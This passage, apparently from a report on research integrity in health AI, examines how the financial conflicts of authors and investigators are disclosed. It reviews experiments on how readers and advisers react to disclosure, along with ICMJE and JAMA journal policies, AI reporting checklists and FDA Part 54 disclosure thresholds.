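The best argument for disclosing amounts is that "owns stock" puts a $300 interest and a $200,000 interest in the same category. Amounts would also let researchers check whether larger stakes go with more positive results, which would be better evidence of influence than knowing only whether authors own stock. Some authors already give figures for smaller interests. In the dermatology paper, one outside author reports a $25,000 grant for work on ethics and AI, while the sixteen Google authors give no figure for their stock. Regulators already use dollar thresholds for some researchers' holdings.

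Privacy is a serious objection to disclosing the exact value of an author's stock. Company stock is a large part of many employees' savings, so an exact figure would reveal to colleagues and strangers roughly how well off they are. This seems a lot to ask of a junior engineer who helped label the data. Broad bands, such as under $10,000 or over $1 million, would protect privacy better and still separate most small interests from large ones.

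False precision is harder to avoid. Nobody knows exactly what shares in a private company are worth, and a listed company's share price will change between submission and publication. Dollar figures can also mislead readers about which author has more to gain from a study, because most readers would worry more about the larger holding. If a study could change the value of a start-up engineer's $20,000 in equity by 20%, the engineer stands to gain $4,000, which is 13 times as much as the employee with $300,000 in the very large company.

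The same problem affects people who own shares without choosing them. In the Alzheimer's paper, one author says he doesn't invest directly in companies in the field but may hold mutual funds that do. If an outside professor has $300,000 in a fund that keeps 5% of its money in the large company, the professor owns $15,000 of its stock. By the earlier calculation, a study that moved the price by 0.1% would be worth $15 to the professor. If everyone had to declare every holding, interests this small would make the ones that matter hard to find.

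For a start-up, the percentage of the company that an author owns would be more useful than a dollar value. For a very large company, a range would be enough instead of an exact figure, and it would be more important to know whether anyone's bonus depended on the product and whether the company could have blocked the paper's publication.

It also helps to know which decisions the people with a stake stayed out of. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* evaluates a chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. One author founded the company that built it and declares "a direct financial interest in the system evaluated in this study". Another is president of the patient foundation that commissioned and funds the chatbot, and declares that the role is unpaid. According to the paper, neither man helped judge individual conversations or classify failures. Two other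 authors, with no ties to the company or the foundation, reviewed all the conversations classified as critical. Knowing this is much more useful than knowing the value of the founder's shares, though a reader would still want to check how conversations were classified as critical.

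## How readers, peer reviewers and authors react to disclosure

Authors declare their interests so that readers can allow for possible bias. This works only if readers see the declaration, take it seriously and adjust their judgment by roughly the right amount. In several experiments, doctors and peer reviewers made no clear adjustment. In the best-known experiment, doctors marked down good company-funded trials about as heavily as bad ones. None of these experiments focused on AI products, but readers of AI studies rely on the same kind of short declaration.

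### Doctors reading about drug trials

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment with 269 American specialists in internal medicine. The researchers wrote abstracts of trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each doctor read three abstracts, which differed in how rigorous the trial was and what they said about funding. Some named a large drug company, some named the US National Institutes of Health, and some named no funder.

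MDedge's *Just Say No to Industry-Sponsored Studies?* reports that doctors were 32% less likely to prescribe a drug when the trial's abstract named a company as funder than when it named no funder, and about half as likely as when it named the NIH. These figures are actually changes in odds, so if 50% of doctors would prescribe a drug with no funder named, about 40% would prescribe it with a company named. That is still a large effect, similar to that of a clearly worse trial design. Doctors' odds of prescribing were 36% lower after reading about a low-rigour trial than after reading about a medium-rigour one.

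The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, but they downgraded company-funded trials of both kinds by similar amounts, according to Medical Xpress' *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012). However, NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that the doctors knew the trials were invented and the experiment was about funding. They probably paid more attention to the funder than they would have at work.

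In two later experiments, doctors were not told the purpose of the study and each read only one abstract. In one of them, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014), 354 French general practitioners each read one of 75 real abstracts of company-funded drug trials with favourable conclusions. Doctors who saw nothing about funding or financial ties rated their confidence in the conclusions at 3.6 out of 10 on average. The average was 3.8 among those who saw the funder's name, and 3.2 among those who also saw which authors worked for the company or had other financial ties to it.

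That last version is the closest to a health AI paper by the developer's employees. The drop of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.3 lower to 0.4 higher). But Buffel du Vaure and colleagues designed the experiment to detect only large differences, so naming the employees may well have had a moderate effect.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, found that disclosing company funding had at most a small effect on how credible psychiatrists found a study. They emailed 1,566 Dutch psychiatrists a link to an abstract about an invented antipsychotic drug, and 395 completed the survey. The average credibility rating was 4.64 out of 10 when the abstract disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not, and the confidence interval excludes a drop of more than about half a point. Yet the same psychiatrists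 strongly agreed that a drug company can influence study results, rating their agreement 8 out of 10 on average.

The psychiatrists rated the abstract 0.8 points less credible when the new drug did well than when it did badly. Readers who made good use of the disclosure would presumably have doubted a favourable, company-funded result most, but the psychiatrists didn't.

Many doctors never see the disclosure. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which fewer than 20% of trial abstracts in leading journals named the funder, and abstracts also usually omit the authors' own interests.

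### Peer reviewers

*Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial run at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 2014 to 2018. The researchers chose a working journal because they suspected that experiments with made-up abstracts exaggerate the effect of disclosure, since doctors know they are supposed to distrust company money.

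The journal normally hides authors' names and conflicts from its reviewers. During the trial, software emailed about half of the reviewers either the exact text of the authors' disclosures or a statement that the authors had declared no conflicts. The main analysis covers 888 manuscripts that each had at least one reviewer with this information and one without it, so John and colleagues could compare opinions of the same paper.

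Reviewers scored how desirable each manuscript was for publication, from 1 to 5. Those who saw the disclosures gave an average score of 2.74, and those who didn't gave 2.70, a difference of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.14). When authors had declared a conflict, the reviewers who knew about it gave slightly higher scores (2.96 compared with 2.85), though this could be chance. The journal's editors had earlier said that a difference of about 0.4 would typically change their decision on a paper, and the trial was easily large enough to detect a difference of that size.

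Most reviewers had read the email. In a later survey, 78% of those who had received it remembered the information. Reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. But when John and colleagues asked reviewers what score they would have given if they had been in the other group, the average hardly changed, from 2.69 to 2.67.

The trial counted many things as conflicts, including government grants. Of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict, only 115 listed money from a company. For those 115, the difference was 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30), which still rules out a penalty of 0.4 points. The trial doesn't show how reviewers would react to authors who worked for the company whose product they had tested. At many other journals, reviewers can see the authors' names, so they may know that an author works for the company without reading the disclosure.

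John and colleagues point out that nobody tells reviewers what to do with a disclosure. Reviewers could recommend rejection, look harder at the methods or ask for another expert, and there is no agreement on which is right. A reviewer who has already checked the methods might reasonably think the disclosure calls for no further adjustment.

### People who disclose

Disclosure may also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue that disclosure can make advice more biased. Their evidence comes from an experiment with 147 students and six jars of coins. Cain describes the experiment in detail in a dissertation.

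Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to an estimator, who saw it for only about ten seconds. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group, a printed note under the advice warned estimators that the adviser wanted a high guess.

| What the adviser wanted | Average advice | Advice minus adviser's own estimate | Estimator's average error |
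|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator had been warned. Warned estimators seemed to discount the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4, and their guesses were less accurate than those of unwarned estimators.

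Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel that misleading people is fairer once those people know about the conflict. The second is called moral licensing. An author who has declared a job at the developer might likewise feel freer to use strong language in the abstract.

One weakness of the experiment was that people tended to undervalue the jars, so sensibly discounting the advice could make a guess worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, instead used the sale prices of real houses, with 261 people and much more information. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who wanted high guesses suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that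 estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

Sah repeated the house experiment in 2019 and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. There was little or no sign in the new data that estimators behaved differently with disclosure, but in the combined data from both experiments, they were financially worse off with it.

Students playing a game may not behave like professionals. In other experiments, Sah found that professional financial and medical advisers typically gave less biased advice when they disclosed a conflict, perhaps because disclosing reminded them to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the better option was too obvious in some of Sah's experiments, so a biased adviser had to lie knowingly. Disclosure might discourage lies but do nothing about the bias of someone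 who honestly believes the advice. (Cain was defending earlier work of his own, which is also an interest, though not a financial one. The article declares no conflicts.)

Research authors have something in common with both groups. They have a professional reputation for accuracy to protect, but many of their choices, such as the comparator or the wording of a conclusion, are easy to defend either way. Reputation may not solve the problem. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had a reputation to protect, and warn that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse.

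Three experiments in *Nothing to Declare* suggest that disclosure helps when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. Before a study starts, a professor can turn down a consulting fee so as not to have to declare it. An employee of the developer would have to leave the job to avoid the conflict, so this benefit mostly doesn't apply to studies that companies write themselves.

### Why a reader can't correct for a conflict

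A published result combines the product's real effect, chance and any bias. A reader who learns that an author owns stock knows there is a reason for bias, but not whether the result is biased or by how much.

Suppose three companies each report that their software raised a detection rate from 40% to 50%, and employees wrote all three papers. Company A followed its plan, and the ten-point gain is real. Company B measured several outcomes and reported the best one, and the real gain is four points. Company C measured the gain correctly but compared its software with an outdated rival, and the software is no better than current rivals. The three disclosures could be identical, and a reader who took three points off each reported gain would be wrong about all three products.

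The direction of any bias from company funding isn't certain. OpenAI made HealthBench Professional harder for its own models, and the AI Consult study it funded found, if anything, a smaller improvement in doctors' ratings than the trial it didn't fund.

An average taken from many studies doesn't solve the problem. In the Cochrane review, about 64 company-sponsored studies would be favourable for every 50 favourable ones among the same number of other studies. A reader might want to use this ratio to decide how far to trust a favourable result. The table assumes that a study is favourable for 80% of products that work and 20% of products that don't, unless there is bias. It shows two explanations for the extra 14 favourable results. (All the figures except the 64 and the 50 are invented.)

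| 100 studies | Products that work | Favourable results | Favourable results for products that work | Chance that a product with a favourable result works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other studies | 50 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Company studies, if bias produced the extra results | 50 | 64 | 40 | 63% |
| Company studies, if companies test better products | 73 | 64 | 59 | 92% |

The same ratio should make readers trust a favourable company study less if bias explains the ratio, and more if better products do. Both may contribute, and a competing-interest statement doesn't help readers work out how much each does.

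Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people with no idea how a conflict of interest changes advice can't discount the advice properly and may just ignore the disclosure. Even knowing which way the advice is biased may not be enough. In an experiment described in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States (then 281 million) after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

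### Too little doubt or too much

Readers who ignore a disclosure may accept a biased result. Some people even trust an adviser more after a disclosure. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon discuss treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he didn't. The men seem to have taken the admission as a sign of expertise, and readers could easily treat an author's job at a famous AI company the same way.

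Disclosure made in person can also pressure people to agree. On a ferry, a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. When he recommended the ticket, 20% took it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they did, 42% took it, although they trusted him less. People reading a paper don't face this pressure, but a hospital manager meeting the developer's medical adviser might.

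Readers may also wrongly reject a good study because a company paid for it. Kesselheim and colleagues worried about this because company funding lowered the credibility of even large, well-designed trials, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). If doctors distrust all company-funded trials, patients may wait longer for treatments that work. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 people in which the advice was good but the adviser still had to disclose a conflict. Sah and Feiler call the resulting loss of trust the "disclosure penalty".

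The NEJM commentary defends the sceptical doctors, because a trial can look rigorous and still favour the company's drug. The Incidental Economist agrees that it may be rational to trust company-funded trials less, but says it is unclear how much less. In health AI, a reader who dismissed every company study would lose much of the evidence, so it makes more sense to check those studies more closely. John and colleagues suggest that journals could do this by sending papers with serious conflicts to an extra reviewer or an expert in methods.

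Readers may also judge conflicted advice better when they can compare it with independent advice. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone with no conflict, but only if both pieces arrived together, each source's incentives were disclosed, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A hospital choosing an AI product will seldom have two studies that meet these conditions, and for many products it won't have an independent study.

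## What medical journals require

Medical journals let companies fund, run and write up studies of their own products if the authors disclose it, so most of the rules are about disclosure. A few rules also give someone outside the company access to the data, and for eight years *JAMA* required that academic statisticians analyse company-sponsored studies.

### The ICMJE's rules

The ICMJE, a small group of medical journal editors, writes its rules for its members' journals, and many other journals follow them voluntarily. The group encourages this but "has no authority to monitor or enforce it", according to its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025). In May 2025 it stopped listing the journals that claimed to follow its rules, so the reliability of a journal's claim depends on the journal's own checks.

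Company employees can be authors under these rules, and sometimes must be. Anyone who helped design the study or handle the data, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version and accepts responsibility for it should be listed as an author. A company should not make a study look like a university's work by leaving out the engineer who designed it.

ICMJE says a published paper should disclose the funder's role in the study and "any restrictions regarding the submission of the report for publication". Google's standard sentence discloses Alphabet's funding and employees' stock, but it isn't enough by itself because it doesn't cover Alphabet's role or any power to stop a paper. Authors should also explain what access they had to the data. If the funder has a financial interest in the outcome, editors may ask an author to sign a statement that they saw all the data and take responsibility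 for the analysis.

ICMJE also addresses the "no funding" problem by asking authors to report support for an individual's time separately from direct funding of the study. Its example sentence ends "Dr. F's time on the work was supported by B". If the DR. INFO authors did their study as part of their jobs, a similar sentence about Synduct would have made the funding clear.

ICMJE's January 2025 update didn't change the rules on authors' disclosures, but its January 2026 update changed several rules that matter for company studies. The rules already said authors should avoid agreements that let a funder limit their access to the data or their freedom to analyse and publish it, and ICMJE seems to have strengthened that "should" to "must". It also added that authors shouldn't list funders that contributed nothing to the work.

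The most important addition is about access to data. According to ICMJE's marked-up text, all authors should be able to review the data behind the results. When university and company researchers work together, at least one university author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Research agreements should guarantee this access, and editors may ask which authors used it.

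This makes it harder for a company to hand a professor a finished table and ask for a signature. But the rule doesn't require the professor to redo the analysis, and it does nothing when every author works for the company. ICMJE also placed it among its rules for clinical trials, so authors of a benchmark paper might not think it applies to them. (The 2026 update has a new section on AI too, but that is about using AI to write and review papers.)

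### The disclosure form

Member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) require authors to fill in its disclosure form, which dates from February 2021. In the first of the form's 13 rows, authors list all support for the paper since planning began, including study materials and help with writing. The other rows cover the past 36 months and include grants, consulting fees, patents, board positions and free equipment or services. Free computing credits for a study therefore belong on the form even if the authors received no money.

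The disclosure form has a single row for "Stock or stock options". Authors name the company but don't have to state the amount, which of the two they hold, or when they can sell. The form doesn't mention restricted stock units, so a careful employee would list them in that row or under "other financial or non-financial interests".

The ICMJE disclosure form has no separate row for employment. When ICMJE invited comments on a draft, one person asked for a field for drug-company employees, who were "always confused" about where to put their salaries, according to the comments published in 2020. ICMJE didn't add one to the final form. This rarely matters for current employees, because the paper usually lists their employer under their names. But if a researcher left the developer for a university last year, the paper lists the university, and the form has no obvious row for the old job. After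 36 months, the old job generally doesn't have to be declared.

The form also covers ties to companies other than the one whose product is being tested. Someone who writes a paper on high blood pressure, for example, should declare ties to any maker of blood-pressure drugs, even if the paper never mentions that company's drugs. By the same logic, someone who tests OpenAI's chatbot while consulting for Google should declare the Google work. This disclosure is useful because an outside tester can have a reason to want a product to fail.

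ICMJE redesigned its disclosure form partly to stop authors from deciding for themselves what counts as a conflict. *A Disclosure Form for Work Submitted to Medical Journals* (2020) explains that authors now complete a checklist and readers decide what matters. This is an improvement because authors are poor judges of their own conflicts, but it leaves the hard part to readers, who often don't know how to adjust for what they learn.

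### Stricter rules for editorials

Journals have mostly limited outright bans on authors with conflicts of interest to editorials and review articles. Unlike a research paper, an editorial has no methods for readers to examine, so they have to rely on the writer's judgment.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) introduced the first conflict-of-interest policy at a major medical journal in 1984, according to *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, an article by former *NEJM* editors. Researchers who wrote papers for the journal had to disclose their financial ties to health companies, and the journal published the significant ones. In 1990 it also barred people from writing editorials or reviews if they had any financial interest in a company they discussed, or in its competitors.

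The journal didn't always enforce the ban. California Healthline's *NEJM* describes a favourable review of hair-loss treatments by a professor who had received $1.7 million in research funding from two of their makers. The professor had signed the standard statement denying such ties, and one or more editors may have told authors that a misleading answer was acceptable. *NEJM* later limited the ban to "significant" interests, which it defined as $10,000 a year, according to The Tan Sheet's *Conflict of interest*.

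In 2015 *NEJM* ran a series of articles questioning whether suspicion of industry had gone too far. Godlee (2015), then editor of *The BMJ*, saw this as an apparent retreat in *Conflict of interest*. *The BMJ* had decided to phase out editorials and clinical education articles by authors with financial ties to industry. *The Lancet* has also rejected commentaries and reviews by people who had recently worked for, or held shares in, a relevant company. But Loder, Brizzell and Godlee (2015), in *Revisiting the commercial-academic interface in medical journals*, acknowledged that many doctors discount sound studies because a company paid for them.

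None of these bans applies to research papers, so an OpenAI employee might be barred from writing a *BMJ* editorial about a study of ChatGPT but could still submit the study itself.

### JAMA's requirement for independent analysis

From 2005, *JAMA* required statisticians at an academic institution to analyse company-funded studies, rather than only the company's own statisticians. The version of the rule that the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (2005) quoted required these academic statisticians to have access to the raw data. Several well-known trials had had problems with data integrity, statistical analysis or incomplete reporting, according to Policy & Medicine's *JAMA drops requirement for independent statistical analysis for industry funded trials* (2013).

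The case of the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows what can go wrong in an analysis. In 2001 its maker told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that 29 of 1,067 patients on the drug (2.7%) and 17 of 1,075 on placebo (1.6%) had died in its trials. These figures came from an "on-treatment" analysis, which concentrates on the time when patients are taking their pills and can miss someone who feels ill, stops the drug and dies later. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) conclude that this approach minimised the apparent risk, and that the company didn't promptly give the FDA its other analyses of deaths. *JAMA*'s rule didn't cover figures given to a regulator, but a company could make the same choice in a paper. An outside statistician with all the data could run both the on-treatment analysis and one that includes later deaths.

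The rule also gave the journal someone to hold responsible. Catherine DeAngelis, then *JAMA*'s editor, told American Medical News (2010) that if anyone questioned an analysis, the editor could call the statistician's dean. A dean has authority over the statistician and usually has no stake in the product.

Rothman and Evans (2005), in *Extra scrutiny for industry funded trials*, called the policy unfair and absurd. They compared it to giving papers from some countries a tougher review because fraud was more common there. The comparison isn't very convincing, since a company's interest in a particular result is a more direct reason for concern than an author's nationality. (Rothman worked for a nonprofit research organisation that had drug companies among its clients, as the article disclosed.)

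Their practical objections were better. They asked whether a retired company statistician who joined a university would count as academic, and whether a professor would still be independent after taking the company's money. They expected some academics to make a business of approving companies' analyses. They also pointed out that companies mostly get the results they want by choosing which questions to ask, which no check on the statistics would catch. In a 2006 reply to *JAMA*'s editors, they asked which of the known scandals an academic statistician would have prevented. They added that academics have their own biases and usually escape the scrutiny that regulators give to companies.

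After the rule took effect, *JAMA* published far fewer company-supported trials, while two rival journals published more. Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010), in *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies*, counted randomised trials in the three years before and after July 2005. The table counts a trial as company-supported if a company gave any money, drugs or equipment. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

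| Journal | Company-supported trials before | Company-supported trials after |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 107 of 178 (60%) | 63 of 133 (47%) |
| *NEJM* | 155 of 258 (60%) | 196 of 276 (71%) |
| *The Lancet* | 106 of 199 (53%) | 129 of 210 (61%) |

*JAMA* published 44 fewer company-funded trials, while the other two journals together published 64 more. Companies probably sent their trials to journals without the rule. If so, the rule may have better protected *JAMA*'s readers, but it did little to improve the medical literature as a whole.

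The details don't fit this explanation very well, though. Trials funded entirely by companies fell only from 49 to 39 in *JAMA*, while jointly funded ones fell from 23 to 5. Academic statisticians usually analyse jointly funded trials anyway, so the rule shouldn't have discouraged researchers from submitting them. Wager and colleagues knew how many papers *JAMA* received in total but not how many came from each funding source, so they couldn't tell whether companies submitted fewer papers or *JAMA* rejected more of them.

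*JAMA* dropped the requirement in June 2013. Its editor, Howard Bauchner, wrote that trial reporting had improved and that some people saw the rule as a barrier to publication. He added that the academic analyses generally hadn't changed the results meaningfully in his two years as editor. No other major medical journal had adopted the rule, according to American Medical News' *JAMA changes editorial policy on trial-data analysis* (2013).

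The second analyses rarely changed anything, which is reassuring, but they covered only papers that companies were willing to have checked. A company with a doubtful analysis could submit to another journal, and one that expected a check had a reason to be careful. Published re-analyses of trials seem much less reassuring. *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* found that 13 of the re-analyses (35%) led to a different interpretation from the original paper. However, a re-analysis is probably easier to publish if it disagrees with the original, and few of the teams were entirely independent. The changes also did not mostly go against the treatments, since nine of the 13 suggested treating more patients and only one suggested treating fewer.

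*JAMA*'s old rule would have required an academic statistician to also analyze the data from a company-sponsored study like the one of AIxMed's urine test, in which two company employees did all the formal analysis. For many AI studies this would be fairly cheap, because a product's answers on 1,000 scans and the correct answers fit in a spreadsheet. The statistician could find scoring errors or a missing subgroup, but couldn't tell from the spreadsheet whether the company had picked easy scans.

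### Protocols, data and code

When *JAMA* dropped the rule, it kept several others that make selective analysis easier to detect. Authors still had to register their trials, submit the protocol and statistical plan with all amendments, and explain any change made after the trial began. *JAMA* could also ask for the whole dataset and analyse it itself. These requirements guard against reporting only the best of ten outcomes at least as well as an outside statistician does, provided an editor or reviewer compares the documents.

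For AI products, access to the code can matter as much as access to the data. Nature Portfolio, which publishes *Nature Medicine*, has required authors to give editors and reviewers, on request, any new code central to a paper's conclusions. Its editors can accept practical reasons for not sharing code more widely, or reject the paper. Even with all the analysis code, outsiders may be unable to repeat a test, because the product's model can be secret or no longer available.

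### Reporting guidelines for AI studies

For randomised trials, ICMJE refers authors to the CONSORT reporting guideline, a checklist of what a paper should include. The 2025 version has items on the sources of funding and other support, on the funders' role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting, and on the authors' conflicts of interest. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension, adds items on the version of the algorithm and on whether others can access the product or its code.

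The 2022 DECIDE-AI guideline, for early studies of AI in real clinics, is more specific about developers. Authors should disclose any role that commercial companies played, not only funding. They should also report each change to the system during the study, including when and why it was made and any effect on the results. Google's AMIE study was an early clinical study of this kind, and it reported a switch of models halfway through.

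Other checklists cover other kinds of study. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, and STARD-AI (2025) is for tests of diagnostic accuracy. Both include funding and the funders' role, and TRIPOD+AI also covers code availability. CHART (2025) is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, and includes the model's name and version. Most of the eye-care studies left out the version.

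All of these guidelines govern how a study is reported, not who may run it. A company could choose the comparator, analyse the data and write the paper, and the paper could still satisfy every item by disclosing the company's role.

Companies may follow the checklists better than others do. Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 178 hand surgery trials. They judged that 18 of the 32 industry-funded trials (56%) adhered to CONSORT, compared with 29 of the 102 trials with no funding (28%). The industry-funded trials also had a favourable main result somewhat more often (47% compared with 37%), but this difference could easily be chance. A completely reported trial can still have a weak comparator, though the reporting helps readers find it.

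### How well authors follow the rules

Researchers can check some declarations against public records of what companies paid doctors. Guimarães and colleagues cite two studies that found significant discrepancies between declarations and payment records. An older comparison, published in *NEJM* in 2009, used payments that five makers of artificial hips and knees had been required to make public. Surgeons presenting at a large orthopaedic conference had declared 71% of the payments they received, and about 79% of those directly related to their presentations. Surgeons may have left out some payments because they honestly misjudged what was relevant, and ICMJE's checklist is meant to remove that kind of judgment.

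Checks against payment databases work only for the people and companies those databases cover. They can show that a doctor who rated a product's answers also received consulting fees from a device maker, but they are little use for an engineer with stock options in a start-up, because the databases mostly cover doctors and hospitals.

Statements about access to data can be wrong too. *JAMA* and its sister journals still require at least one author to state that they had full access to all the data. *Is “Full Access to All the Data” Necessary?* (2026) argues that this statement is false in up to 100 of the journals' articles, which used TriNetX, an online platform for analysing pooled patient records. The same could easily happen in health AI, where a company may let outside researchers run queries on its users' conversations without handing over the conversations. Authors could describe their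 access more accurately by stating what they could see and what the company kept.

### Studies published outside journals

Journals can enforce their rules only on papers submitted to them. Much of the evidence on health AI first appears as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. The ICMJE advises authors to choose preprint archives that require them to disclose their interests and funding, but no journal editor checks these disclosures, and nobody has to compare the paper with its protocol.

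Many preprints include a competing-interest statement, as Google's and Synduct's did. Gaps in the study's records are often more serious. *JAMA*, for example, requires authors to register their trials, but the preprint on the OpenAI-funded study of AI Consult has no registration number.

Companies also publish results in blog posts, benchmark releases and system cards, which developers issue with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Readers can easily see the conflict of interest in a post on OpenAI's own website, but they usually don't get the other information a journal would ask for, such as the original study plan, the results for every outcome and an account of who rated the answers. For example, a journal reviewer could have asked OpenAI for the starting rate before it announced that flagged factual problems had fallen by 71%.

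There are good reasons to publish some results without waiting for a journal. The *Nature Medicine* paper on the AI Consult trial came out more than a year after the first patients enrolled, and by then newer models were available. Users also benefit from hearing about safety problems quickly. A company could still follow most of the reporting rules in a blog post on launch day. It could name the version it tested, link to the dated plan, list all the outcomes and say which employees did the analysis. This would add perhaps a page to the announcement, and outsiders could start checking the result straight away.

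## What regulators require

A company that wants to sell a medical device usually has to show its evidence to a regulator or a certified body, even if it publishes nothing in a journal. In the United States and Europe, device law requires the manufacturer to produce that evidence. The manufacturer typically pays for the studies and chooses their design, so patients rely on someone else to check the work.

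The amount of evidence there is to check depends on the device's route to market. Most AI devices in the United States take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which has the strictest requirements. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) write in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the weakness of the 510(k) route is that a device with little evidence behind it can become the standard for the next one.

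The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The guidance had recommended that the evidence for riskier software be reviewed by people with nothing to gain from the product. It was never binding, so its withdrawal didn't change the law.

### The US rule on investigators' finances

The main US rule on conflicts of interest in these studies is Part 54 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 54), *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (eCFR, 1998). It covers human studies that a company submits in a marketing application and that the company or the FDA relies on to show that the product works. It also covers studies in which a single investigator contributes much of the evidence on safety.

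The FDA's financial disclosure rule covers a 510(k) application that includes a study of this kind. It also covers a published paper that the company relies on, even if outsiders wrote it, according to the agency's guidance, *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (2013).

The rule applies to investigators who directly treat or evaluate the people in the study, and it counts the interests of their spouses and dependent children as theirs. It doesn't apply to hospital staff who only take X-rays or give occasional care. Under the guidance, the rule can also cover studies of blood or tissue samples. Companies often test imaging software by having radiologists read stored scans, but it is less clear whether those radiologists are investigators.

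Part 54 uses the word "sponsor" for anyone who gives a study material support, such as money, services or free use of the product. One study can therefore have several sponsors. The company applying to sell the device must list every investigator and mark those who work for a sponsor, full time or part time. For the others, it must disclose these interests:

| Investigator's interest | When the company must disclose it |
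|---|---|
| Payment that depends on the study's result | Always |
| Patent, royalty or other rights in the product | Always |
| Equity in a sponsor that is a private company | Always, whatever its value |
| Equity in a sponsor that is a listed company | Above $50,000 |
| Other payments from a sponsor, such as consulting fees or research grants | Above $25,000 in total |

Equity and other payments count during the study and for a year afterwards. The $25,000 threshold excludes the cost of running the study. It applies to each sponsor separately, so a doctor who gets $20,000 in consulting fees from the maker of an AI product and another $20,000 from the company that supplies its model doesn't have to disclose either payment, even if both companies supported the study.

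The stricter rule for private companies makes sense because their shares have no public price and one good study can greatly raise their value. In 1994 the FDA proposed a payment threshold of $5,000, according to The Gray Sheet's *Clinical investigator financial disclosure final rule sets $25,000 payment, $50,000 equity threshold*. The final figures date from 1998, and prices have roughly doubled since then, so inflation has made the rule stricter.

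The company signs Form 3454 for investigators with nothing to disclose. For the others, it fills in Form 3455 with the details of each interest and the steps it took to limit bias. The FDA expects actual amounts, and its guidance uses the example of an investigator with $77,000 in stock and $22,000 in consulting fees. Form 3455 is much more informative than the ICMJE form, which doesn't require amounts, but the company sends it to the FDA and not to the study's readers.

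The FDA estimated in a 2025 Federal Register notice that almost all applicants submit the certification form. A company can certify some investigators and disclose the interests of others, so the estimate doesn't mean that almost no investigators have interests.

The biggest gap is that a company must identify the investigators who work for it but doesn't have to say how much of its stock they own. If an employee has $2 million in shares and an outside doctor has $60,000, the FDA gets the details of only the smaller holding. According to the guidance, reviewers look carefully at employees' data because employees may have a lot to gain, but the forms don't show how much. An outside doctor married to an employee also goes on the list as an employee, with no further disclosure.

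### What the FDA can do about a conflict

Part 54 doesn't ban any financial interest. The FDA can refuse to accept an application if the forms are missing and the company can't show that it tried to get the information. If an investigator's interests raise serious doubts about the data, the agency can audit that investigator's data, ask for more analysis or another independent study, or disregard the original study.

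Reviewers can also compare the investigator's results with everyone else's, which most readers of a paper can't do. Suppose ten hospitals each test a product on 100 patients. The detection rate rises by 15 percentage points at the hospital where the investigator owns shares, and by five points at each of the others. The average gain is six points, or five without the shareholder's hospital. The product still seems to work, but the reviewer would want to know why the gain was larger at that hospital.

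Leaving one hospital's data out of the analysis works as a check when the person with the conflict controls only that part of the study. It won't fix the problem if the company chose an outdated comparator, because every hospital will have used it.

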